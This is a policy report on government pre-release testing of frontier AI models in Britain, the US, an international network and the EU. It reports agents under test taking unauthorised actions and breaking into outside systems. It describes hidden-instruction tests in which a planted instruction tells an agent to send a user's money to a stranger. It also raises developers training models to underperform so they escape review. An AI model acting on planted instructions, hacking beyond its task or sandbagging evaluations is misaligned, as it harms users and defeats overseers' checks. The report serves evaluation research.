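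More capable models also made testing riskier. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the institute ran 122 hacking tests on agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and recorded 19 unauthorised actions. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the institute found no resulting harm outside the tests. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation.

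### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

In April 2024 Politico named Google DeepMind as the only major developer to have given Britain early access, but a year later the company faced an accusation of its own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers signed voluntary safety commitments, including one to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments took part in assessing a model's risks. In March 2025 Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it labelled experimental, but did not publish a safety document for it until some weeks later.

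That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that the British institute and other outside testers checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

The parliamentarians had a better case than Google on openness. A safety document published weeks after people start using a model can't inform their decision to start, whatever the company calls the release. On testing, Google's reply did not make clear whether the institute had the model before March. But neither the Seoul commitments nor the Bletchley statement obliged Google to give a government access before release, so the parliamentarians' accusation that Google skipped a test was weaker than their accusation of secrecy.

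### Whether voluntary access gives deeper tests

The main argument for voluntary testing is that testers learn more than they would under a law. A good test needs the developer's help, and a company under a legal duty might supply only what the law specifies and refer any other request to its lawyers. The 2025 work on safeguards supports this argument, as does the history of car emissions testing, where a compulsory test stayed superficial for years.

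However, the early record shows that voluntary access can also be limited. Britain asked for model weights and did not get them. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, testers in 2024 could usually only send prompts to a model and could not see the data that had gone into it. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, told TIME that with the access it then had, some of the experiments needed to rule out dangers could only take place inside the companies. He did not rule out asking for the weights again. Access has improved since then, which may be due as much to the institute's competence as to its lack of legal powers. It had £100 million, about ten times the budget of its American counterpart, and it hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

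A law could also leave room for cooperation. The Ada Lovelace Institute points to medicines, where companies often help regulators decide what a clinical trial should measure, but the regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale. A law could require developers to give testers every major model by a certain date and leave more sensitive forms of access to negotiation. That would have prevented the problem of April 2024 while preserving what the institutes gained later.

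### Whether a tester that companies can refuse can be strict

Critics of the voluntary system argue that an institute will be lenient with companies that can deny it access. There is some direct evidence of this pressure. After the argument over weights, British officials decided that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than pressing them, because the institute could not work without access. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME. He thought this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system.

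The published results don't suggest that the institutes softened their measurements. They reported in 2024 that Claude's safeguards failed routinely, and Anthropic kept working with them. By 2026 the British institute had found serious gaps in every leading model, and Microsoft still signed up. A company loses little from such a finding as long as its competitors get the same one. A report that singled out one product as too dangerous to sell would be a harder test of the relationship, and neither joint report reached a conclusion nearly that severe.

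The pressure is more likely to affect what the institutes withhold. TIME found that the British institute often did not disclose its test results or whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Both reasons are legitimate, but the institute could also use them to withhold a merely embarrassing result, and outsiders couldn't tell. The joint tests had no pass mark, and the public saw the results only after the models were on sale.

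The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wanted Parliament to let the British institute and other regulators demand access to models and block unsafe releases. It noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year. Blocking a release would also require much more confidence in the tests than the institutes have claimed, since a score that changes by ten points between two reports is a poor basis for banning a product. Demanding access does not require that confidence, and the power to do so would remove the institutes' main reason to avoid offending the companies they test.

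## The unpublished American testing framework of 2026

CAISI had negotiated with developers one at a time. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed federal agencies to design a single voluntary framework for testing the most capable models before release. The order put national security agencies in charge and required them only to consult NIST. It covered only one danger, the use of AI for hacking.

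That danger had become more pressing in April, when Anthropic announced that it would give its new model, Mythos, to selected partners first so that they could strengthen their defences before wider release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The order made this kind of staged release a government procedure. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still presented the president as an opponent of heavy regulation and listed the repeal of Biden's AI policies among his achievements.

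### What the order sets up

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking how well models can hack. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The order doesn't define the term further.

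The agencies had the same 60 days to design a framework "with AI developers". For a company that takes part, a release would go roughly like this:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is still working on counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If the NSA's director decides that it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", which get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.
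4. The developer releases the model to everyone else, on a date the order doesn't regulate.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Press reports often shorten this to 30 days "before release". The 30 days are also a maximum, so a company that hands over a model on Friday and gives it to its partners on Monday complies with the order. The NSA presumably has to test a model before designating it, but the order doesn't make clear whether that time counts towards the 30 days.

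The confidentiality terms mostly protect the developer. Officials must guard against leaks, hackers and disloyal insiders, respect the company's intellectual property and accept limits on how they use and disclose what they learn. The order leaves the details open, and the law firm Ropes & Gray advised developers to study them before opting in, because a month of government access to an unreleased model puts valuable secrets at risk. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they have no duty to tell the public anything.

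A final clause bars officials from reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The NSA therefore can't use the framework to block a release, whatever the test results.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that dangerous models could escape review if major developers declined to take part, if agencies defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It adds that a federal store of sensitive model details would attract attackers. The order provided no new money, so agencies had to pay for the work from existing budgets.

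The length of the review had been an issue before the signing. In May, the White House called off the signing of an earlier draft that reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model. A cut to 30 days probably matters little for automated hacking challenges, which testers can run quickly if they have enough computers. It matters more for studies with human participants and for attempts to find new jailbreaks, where more time usually means more findings. For a developer, though, 90 days could mean launching months after its competitors.

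A separate part of the order created a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. The deadline was 2 July, and Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported the launch in mid-July. The clearinghouse doesn't test models, but it includes the people who have to fix vulnerable software.

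### How voluntary the framework was

The clause against licensing applies only to the testing section. Elsewhere, the order leaves the agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, and ten days after the signing, the Department of Commerce used one of those powers against Anthropic.

The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), dated 3 August and written by five Democratic senators, describes what happened. On 12 June the department directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited an undisclosed national security concern, which officials later described as a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the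 restrictions completely on 30 June after private negotiations. OpenAI also limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after talks with the administration.

A developer deciding that summer whether to join a voluntary scheme therefore knew that the same government could take a model off the market almost overnight. This may have encouraged companies to cooperate, though there is no direct evidence that any joined for that reason. Ropes & Gray had already warned of gentler pressure, in which a voluntary scheme becomes the expected standard once most large companies join, and those that stay out risk their reputation.

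The senators wanted to know what standards the administration applied, which officials made the decisions, whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and how a company could appeal. The order states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so a company that thought the NSA had misjudged its model would have no remedy under the order itself.

They also argued that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models, and reported that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June directive. This is weak evidence that customers were switching, because share prices move for many reasons. But the argument doesn't depend on the share price. A hospital or bank that builds a service on one American model has an obvious reason to want a backup if the government can remove that model without notice.

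### A finished framework that few people saw

The agencies met their 1 August deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details of its contents.

It isn't clear how much of the framework the companies helped write. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the morning of the meeting that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be right if the three had read an early version but not the final one. Reviewing a draft is a smaller role than the order's phrase "with AI developers" suggests.

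The White House showed the framework to a select group of technology companies that month. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that smaller companies and those that publish their models openly had generally been left out of the conversations. The published reports don't list everyone who attended.

In September the public still couldn't read the framework. CBS News (2026) reported that companies didn't have to publish their results or even disclose that they were taking part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing that month. The public knew this only because OpenAI chose to disclose it, and still couldn't learn whether the NSA had designated Astra as a covered frontier model, how long the government had it, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

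| Part of the arrangement | What outsiders could find out |
|---|---|
| Executive order | Full text |
| Rules of the framework | Unclassified, but shown only to selected companies |
| Benchmarks and threshold | Classified |
| Participants | Only those that identify themselves |
| Test results | Only what a company or the government chooses to release |

This makes it hard to tell how far the framework has moved from draft to enforcement. The drafting was complete by August, and OpenAI's statement is some evidence of adoption. It is unknown whether the agencies applied the same test to every company that submitted a model.

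### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep parts of such a test secret. Publishing a set of hacking tasks, with the scores that worry the government, would show a hostile state which attacks American officials think AI can now carry out. Even Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that details useful to attackers should stay classified.

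Secrecy also makes the test harder to game. Carmakers tuned their cars to do well on the driving cycle, and a developer that knew the tasks could similarly train a model to fail them, so that it stayed below the threshold and avoided the review. Keeping the exact threshold secret makes this harder, because the developer can't tell how poorly the model has to perform.

Another reason for confidentiality is to protect developers' trade secrets. Testers may learn how a company built its model or which of its safeguards are weak, and few companies would volunteer for tests if competitors could read the findings.

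These are reasons to withhold the tasks, the threshold and some of the findings, but not the procedure. A foreign intelligence service would gain very little from knowing how long a review lasts, who chooses the trusted partners or how a company can dispute a decision. Although the administration kept the framework from the public, it seems to have accepted part of this distinction, since according to Constantin it classified the benchmarks and thresholds but not the framework itself.

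### What the critics wanted published

On 9 September a coalition wrote to the president asking him to release the framework. Rocco, in *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House*, put the number of signatories at 28. They ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) conceded that the government might have to withhold some portions, but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. According to Gold, the non-profit Protect Democracy had already sued the administration under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework and the legal authority behind it.

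The letter overstated the framework's authority by describing it as including the power to deny the public access to a model, which the order expressly doesn't grant. But the June directive had shown that the government holds such a power independently of the framework, and outsiders couldn't check whether a bad result in the framework's tests would lead officials to use it.

The coalition also spoke up for the developers the White House had left out, warning that a framework only the largest companies have read could entrench those companies and help them capture their regulator. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) made the same case. A large developer that knows the procedure can plan its launch around the review and tell customers that its model has been reviewed. Most small developers probably have no model near the threshold, but they can't confirm this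 while the threshold is classified. The order poses a further problem for companies that publish their models' weights, because a staged release makes little sense for a model that anyone can download on the first day.

Homeland Security News Wire argued that a secret framework is worse than none, since the purpose of testing is to give the public a second opinion on a developer's claims. It added that secrecy may lead people to suspect favouritism when the government is content with a model and a grudge when it restricts one. This is a strong argument for publishing the criteria. But the claim that no framework would be better goes too far, because a secret test can still do some good if it finds a flaw that the developer fixes before release.

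### An outside check on the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published in October, makes the most detailed proposal for reform. It mainly objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides whether a model meets it. If the benchmark is badly designed, no qualified expert outside the agencies is in a position to notice. The paper also objects that the order has no criteria for trusted partners, although that status gives a company early access to the most capable models.

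Under the 2026 framework, a developer may not know that its model is covered until the NSA tells it. By contrast, when the NSA's computer security centre graded products against the Orange Book, vendors could read the criteria and argue about them.

The federation wants the Pentagon to use federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon. They have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict work for anyone else, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Officials would make the final decision. The federation compares this to FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a product and government agencies authorise its use.

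It also proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A regional electricity company could then work out whether it qualified without needing contacts in the federal government.

The plan would avoid the problem with the Common Criteria, where vendors chose and paid their own examiners. It would do less to make assessors independent of the government. The research centres work under contract to the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so an assessor that criticised the NSA's benchmark would be criticising part of its main customer. The federation admits that the extra step would take time and resources but considers this manageable. Because the window is at most 30 days, the assessors would probably have to review the benchmark in advance rather than each model as it arrived.

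Publishing the criteria for trusted partners is the easier reform because it would reveal nothing about the tests. It would also address the suspicion that early access depends on political connections.

### CAISSI's money, leaders and missing reports

The order doesn't mention CAISI (now called CAISSI), the government centre with the most experience of testing unreleased models. Ropes & Gray called the order the administration's first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation, overlooking the centre's earlier tests. Semafor expected the framework to mirror tests already under way, so the centre may still have contributed to it.

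CAISSI was poorly equipped for such a role. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published in November, it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST then took over as acting director, in addition to his main job.

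Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't respond to specific questions, so the claim is plausible but unconfirmed. Critics feared that political staff could soften findings to please the technology industry, though the AP report gives no example of an altered finding. Others thought that closer contact with the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, which it needed.

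The Associated Press also wrote that CAISSI "has stopped publishing its research", which is too sweeping. CAISSI stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and members of Congress began asking about those reports in August. Other work continued to appear, including the guidance on incidents and Scale AI's DualChem benchmark in October, but neither contains CAISSI's own assessment of a named model.

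Those assessments were the information outsiders most needed. The 2024 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were detailed enough for readers to find inconsistencies between them. By late 2026 models had become far better at hacking, and the government was publishing less about how it tested them.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The administration's next step concerned companies' internal practices. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the development of new models and committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence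 Force* notes that Altman and Elon Musk also backed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed on a text that applied to all of them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It asks each company to take four steps:

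- Introduce internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- Set up an internal team to monitor safety.
- Hire an outside auditor.
- Have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

The auditors are supposed to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies also promised to work to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This goes beyond the June order in one respect, because the framework's benchmark measures how well a model can hack, while the accord also covers whether it hacks without being asked. But the accord relies on the companies and auditors they hire, rather than on government testers as the framework does.

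The accord has no legal force. Its supporters called it "morally binding", and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that it leaves room for later federal legislation. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is another of its leaders. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that falsely claimed to comply with the accord might in principle face a penalty. Nobody has tested this, and according to the Associated Press, the administration hadn't explained by early November how it would monitor the companies.

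Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, saw the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that left questions open. One is who checks the auditors, which Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called a giant loophole in the deal. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit if accreditation became compulsory, but her question is still fair. Some insiders suspected vendors under the Common Criteria of shopping for lenient laboratories, but those vendors at least had to choose accredited ones. An AI company that hires its own auditor has the same incentive to choose a lenient one. Even if it wants a strict auditor, it can't be confident of choosing well, because there is no agreed standard for such an audit.

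On 3 December, task force members met the signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI, which it owns. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they set.

| Commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for introducing internal controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
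| "Aim" for the board committee to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The meeting produced a timetable but no audit results. Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably audit against. Those standards are internal, so each of the six companies could meet the January deadline with a different document.

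## Joint tests by the international network of AI institutes

The White House's framework and accord bind nobody outside the United States. The main attempt to agree on testing methods across borders is a network that governments set up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members changed its mandate and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain coordinates it.

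The Network is not backed by a treaty and has no power to make developers hand over a model or fix one. Most of the models in its joint tests were available for anyone to download.

Companies and civil society groups are not members of the network. People from industry attended the San Diego meeting, and people from both industry and civil society joined the members in Seoul in July 2026. Only public bodies took part in the joint tests, but industry supplied much of the material. In the 2025 multilingual safety test, for example, 400 of the 699 prompts came from MLCommons, a consortium that includes AI companies, and 251 came from a Meta project.

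### The pilot and the multilingual test

The Network has published three joint exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of who did what in them, reports that the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot in November 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks. The American institute ran one, a general-knowledge test in 14 languages, and found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

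The testers used two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to see how well their tools could work together. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* presents lessons about method rather than the model, and the later exercises had the same emphasis.

| Test | Models | Languages | Size | Human and automated graders disagreed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
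| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one benchmark | 3 benchmarks | – |
| Multilingual safety, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | 10 | Up to 699 prompts per language | Up to 18.9% of answers |
| Agents: fraud and leaks, July 2025 | One closed, one open | 9 | 156 tasks per language | 15% to 41% of results |
| Agents: hacking, July 2025 | Two open | English | 119 challenges, ten attempts each | – |

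Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Britain led the cybersecurity part, for which France supplied its own benchmark. The better-documented part covered languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues describe it in detail in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026).

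Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore's institute ran each prompt once on both models. A third language model, known as the judge, marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. The members' human graders then marked the answers too, and their marks overrode the judge's where they differed.

One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. They were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, but within about 10 to 15 percentage points. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

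The judge's ratings differed from people's on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). Usually the model had opened with a warning but then given the harmful advice, and the judge rated the answer acceptable because of the warning.

Even a modest rate of disagreement between the judge and human graders can mean a large error in the result. Japan's institute compared their marks for 400 Japanese answers from one model. The human graders rejected 81 answers, and the judge rejected 41 of those same 81 and no others. A test that relied on the judge alone would have reported a failure rate of 10% instead of 20%. The true disagreement may have been larger, because the human graders could see the judge's marks while they worked.

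Translation also caused problems. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and most of the rest in Mandarin, so its score is a poor measure of how safely it writes Cantonese. The Canadian grader of the Cantonese answers also found that some prompts no longer asked for anything wrong. One was meant to tempt the model into infringing the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

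A model could also pass by misunderstanding the prompt. One French prompt told a model to avoid discussing space travel and then asked it to decode a scrambled question about the first crewed moon landing. The model decoded it as a question about the world's largest country and passed.

### Testing agents for fraud and leaks

The third exercise, in July 2025, was the largest so far. Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

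For the work on fraud and leaks, the testers gave agents simulated tools, such as email and banking functions, and three kinds of task:

- Harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passed only if it refused outright.
- Ordinary requests that led the agent to a file or web page with a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent had to ignore or refuse the hidden instruction, and it failed if it refused the user's own request.
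- Ordinary requests that needed care, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password. The agent had to leave out the password or ask the user what to do.

Each of the two models tried 156 tasks once in each of nine languages, for about 2,800 runs in all. The larger, closed model passed about 46% of the time on average and the smaller, open one about 23%. These rates were much lower than those in the multilingual test, though the models and topics also differed.

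An agent could fail a task either by doing harm or by being unable to operate the tools well enough to finish an ordinary request. The second kind of failure occurred in about 30% of ordinary tasks in English. But incompetence could also raise a model's score. In Farsi, the agents often followed a hidden instruction less successfully than in English, apparently because they had more trouble with the translated tools. Canada's institute, which graded the Farsi results, expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

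The wording of the tools also affected whether agents succeeded. In one Hindi task, an agent failed because it translated people's names into English and the tool accepted only the exact Hindi spelling. Another agent left the names as they were and succeeded.

South Korea's institute compared 239 results in English with results for the same tasks in Korean. In 50 cases the agent passed in English and failed in Korean, and in nine the reverse happened. Random variation between runs would have produced a more even split, so the difference is probably real, although stricter grading in Korean could explain some of it. The institute noticed that agents working in Korean tended to proceed with a task in cases where agents working in English first asked a question.

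### The same results under two graders

Two judge models graded the agents, and each disagreed with people more often than the judge in the multilingual test had. An agent's record is harder to grade than a single answer because the grader has to follow a series of actions. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts, and both judges treated the request as innocent.

Disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The summary gives 41% as the highest overall rate in any language, which may be too low, since the chapter on Hindi gives one judge's disagreement rate as 44% on fraud and 52% on leaks.

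Japan's institute published the clearest comparison. Its staff and a judge model graded the same English results, with the following pass rates.

| Type of task | Model 1, human graders | Model 1, judge | Model 2, human graders | Model 2, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request (93 tasks) | 49% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Hidden instruction (38 tasks) | 66% | 26% | 8% | 13% |
| Ordinary request needing care (25 tasks) | 68% | 68% | 28% | 72% |
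| All 156 tasks | 56% | 56% | 26% | 46% |

The last row follows from the other three. On ordinary requests that needed care, people thought Model 1 behaved far better than Model 2, but the judge, assessing the same behaviour, put Model 2 slightly ahead.

The total for Model 1 is misleading in another way. The judge passed it on 15 more of the harmful requests than people did and on 15 fewer of the tasks with a hidden instruction. These differences cancelled out, so people and the judge each passed it on 88 of the 156 tasks. An institute that compared only the overall pass rates would have concluded that the judge worked.

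Some of the judges' mistakes came from their instructions. An early prompt listed only the ways an agent could fail, and the judge then marked some successes as failures, so the organisers rewrote it to define passes too. The new prompt still asked the judge to work out whether a request was malicious, which the testers already knew. France's institute tried a version without this question. This should prevent errors like the one about the stolen accounts, but France tested it only as a proof of concept, on a different model.

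### Temperature, attempts and faulty tasks

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office examined how test settings affect hacking scores. They used 40 challenges from Cybench, which the joint British and American pre-release tests had also used, and 79 from an easier benchmark, InterCode. In each challenge, the agent has to break into or decode something to find a hidden string of text. The testers ran every challenge ten times on two open models, which the report calls E and F, and then changed one setting at a time.

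Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried more than twice as many different actions on InterCode, but its average score fell by 39%. Model F hardly reacted, perhaps because its other settings already limited the randomness. In the work on fraud and leaks, South Korea's institute varied the temperature for another model and found no significant effect. A shared protocol that fixed one temperature for every model would therefore put some of them at a disadvantage. Seah and colleagues sensibly recommend trying several settings on a few tasks before the full test. (Their list of key findings swaps the two models, so anyone who read only that list would worry about the wrong one.)

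The number of attempts matters because agents are inconsistent. Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode challenges on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model E did the same on 39. However, five attempts were nearly as good as ten for estimating the average success rate.

Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect, and doubling the text a model could process in each run, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark mattered most. In one set of baseline runs, the models succeeded in 57% and 68% of attempts on InterCode but only 8% and 11% on Cybench.

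Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one challenge called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed runs and 13% of Model E's. An automated scan found trouble reaching the internet in nearly all of the roughly 40 hardest InterCode challenges but very few of the easy ones, so some challenges may have looked hard partly because the agent was offline. Seah and colleagues think more capable models would probably have worked around these faults, but accept that the scores may be too low.

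### Who designed the tests and who ran them

An institute can help design a test without running it. Whoever runs the test can notice a broken tool, fix it and try again, while an institute that only receives the output has to ask someone else to do this. Adan and colleagues studied this division of work by coding 29 records, one for each member in each exercise it joined.

| Member | Exercises led | Exercises with a design role | Exercises in which it ran models |
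|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| European Union | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A design role means leading an exercise or contributing something new, such as tasks or metrics. In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs. Kenya's part grew from grading and analysing answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore's institute ran those tasks and supplied the grading instructions. Canada translated and graded results in Cantonese and Farsi. Canada is a rich country, so money alone doesn't explain who runs the tests.

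Adan and colleagues caution that these records come from published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. The pilot report names only its three leaders. An institute may have run a model even if the report doesn't mention it. The records also can't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models and couldn't, or agreed to specialise in something else. Reports also differ on who led the agent exercise. Seah and colleagues name Singapore and Britain, while the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) adds Japan.

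The paper also suggests a link between control and accuracy, since automated grading of agents was least reliable in the languages of members with the least control over the tests. It notes that the records can't establish a cause. The evidence for the link is also weak. Singapore's institute, which ran the tests, graded the Hindi results itself, and neither Hindi nor Telugu has a home institute in the Network. In the multilingual test, the judge did worst in Japanese, although Japan helped lead the exercise and ran tests of its own. Kiswahili was not among the six languages with the most disagreement.

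The argument about dependence is stronger. Adan and colleagues point out that Kenya has no documented right to rerun the tests or continue them. This is less of a problem for the multilingual test, because its prompts, software and both models are public, and Kenya could repeat it with enough computing power. But the agent exercise included a closed model, which its developer could withdraw. The paper recommends that every participant get direct access to models and lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring. That would probably make joint tests slower, but it would also give native speakers a chance to fix a faulty tool before the results came in.

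### The American absence in 2025

The United States helped lead the pilot, but its only recorded role in the second exercise was some input on the cybersecurity analysis. The AI Security Institute does not list it as a participant in the agent exercise. Adan and colleagues note the absence without giving a reason. The exercise was published in July 2025, a month after the American institute became CAISI, so a change of priorities is a plausible explanation, but there is no direct evidence for it.

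The United States stayed involved in the Network despite this absence. The agent exercise ran Cybench with code that CAISI had written, CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting that December, and the United States was still a member in July 2026. The absence meant that the exercise lost some expertise, but probably little access to models, since three of the four models it tested as agents in its main runs were open.

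### The best-practice document of July 2026

The Network completed its first best-practice document around the time of the Seoul meeting. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that it is meant for third-party evaluators and builds on NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks, AI 800-2. It gives advice on four matters:

- how to define what an evaluation is supposed to find out and choose benchmarks that fit;
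- how to make evaluations comparable, both in the settings that produce a model's answers and in the rules for scoring them;
- how to improve prompts and tools in several rounds, so that the test reflects what the model can do;
- how to run the test, keep logs and find bugs.

This advice addresses many of the problems in the joint exercises. For instance, an evaluator who read the logs would have found the misnamed file. But the document does not cover tests of agents, where the Network's own results were least reliable. The members plan to work on agents next.

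Three members published their own answers to other open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about how to test a whole AI system, including the software around the model, and recommended grading it with a combination of fixed rules, judge models and people. France's institute advised evaluators with little time or money to start from the decision their work will inform, and to run quick, inexpensive tests first to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. Canada's institute wrote about how much evaluators should disclose. The Network has not adopted these views as common rules.

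There is little sign yet that anyone uses the document. Its announcement names no institute or developer that has committed to following it. Adan and colleagues report that by October 2026 the Network had published no joint exercise since the one on agents, which came out a year before the document. Good evidence of adoption would be a report in which two institutes followed the document separately, tested the same model and got the same score.

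## The European code of practice and the delayed technical standards

The Network can only recommend good practice, but the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has legally required developers of the most capable models to evaluate them since 2 August 2025. The Act, which lawmakers passed in 2024, describes its testing duties briefly and leaves the detail to two other kinds of document, each written by a different group.

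Experts appointed by the European Commission wrote a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The code came out about ten weeks late. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing harmonised standards for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, in their joint committee, JTC 21. These standards fell so far behind that the EU postponed the duties that depended on them.

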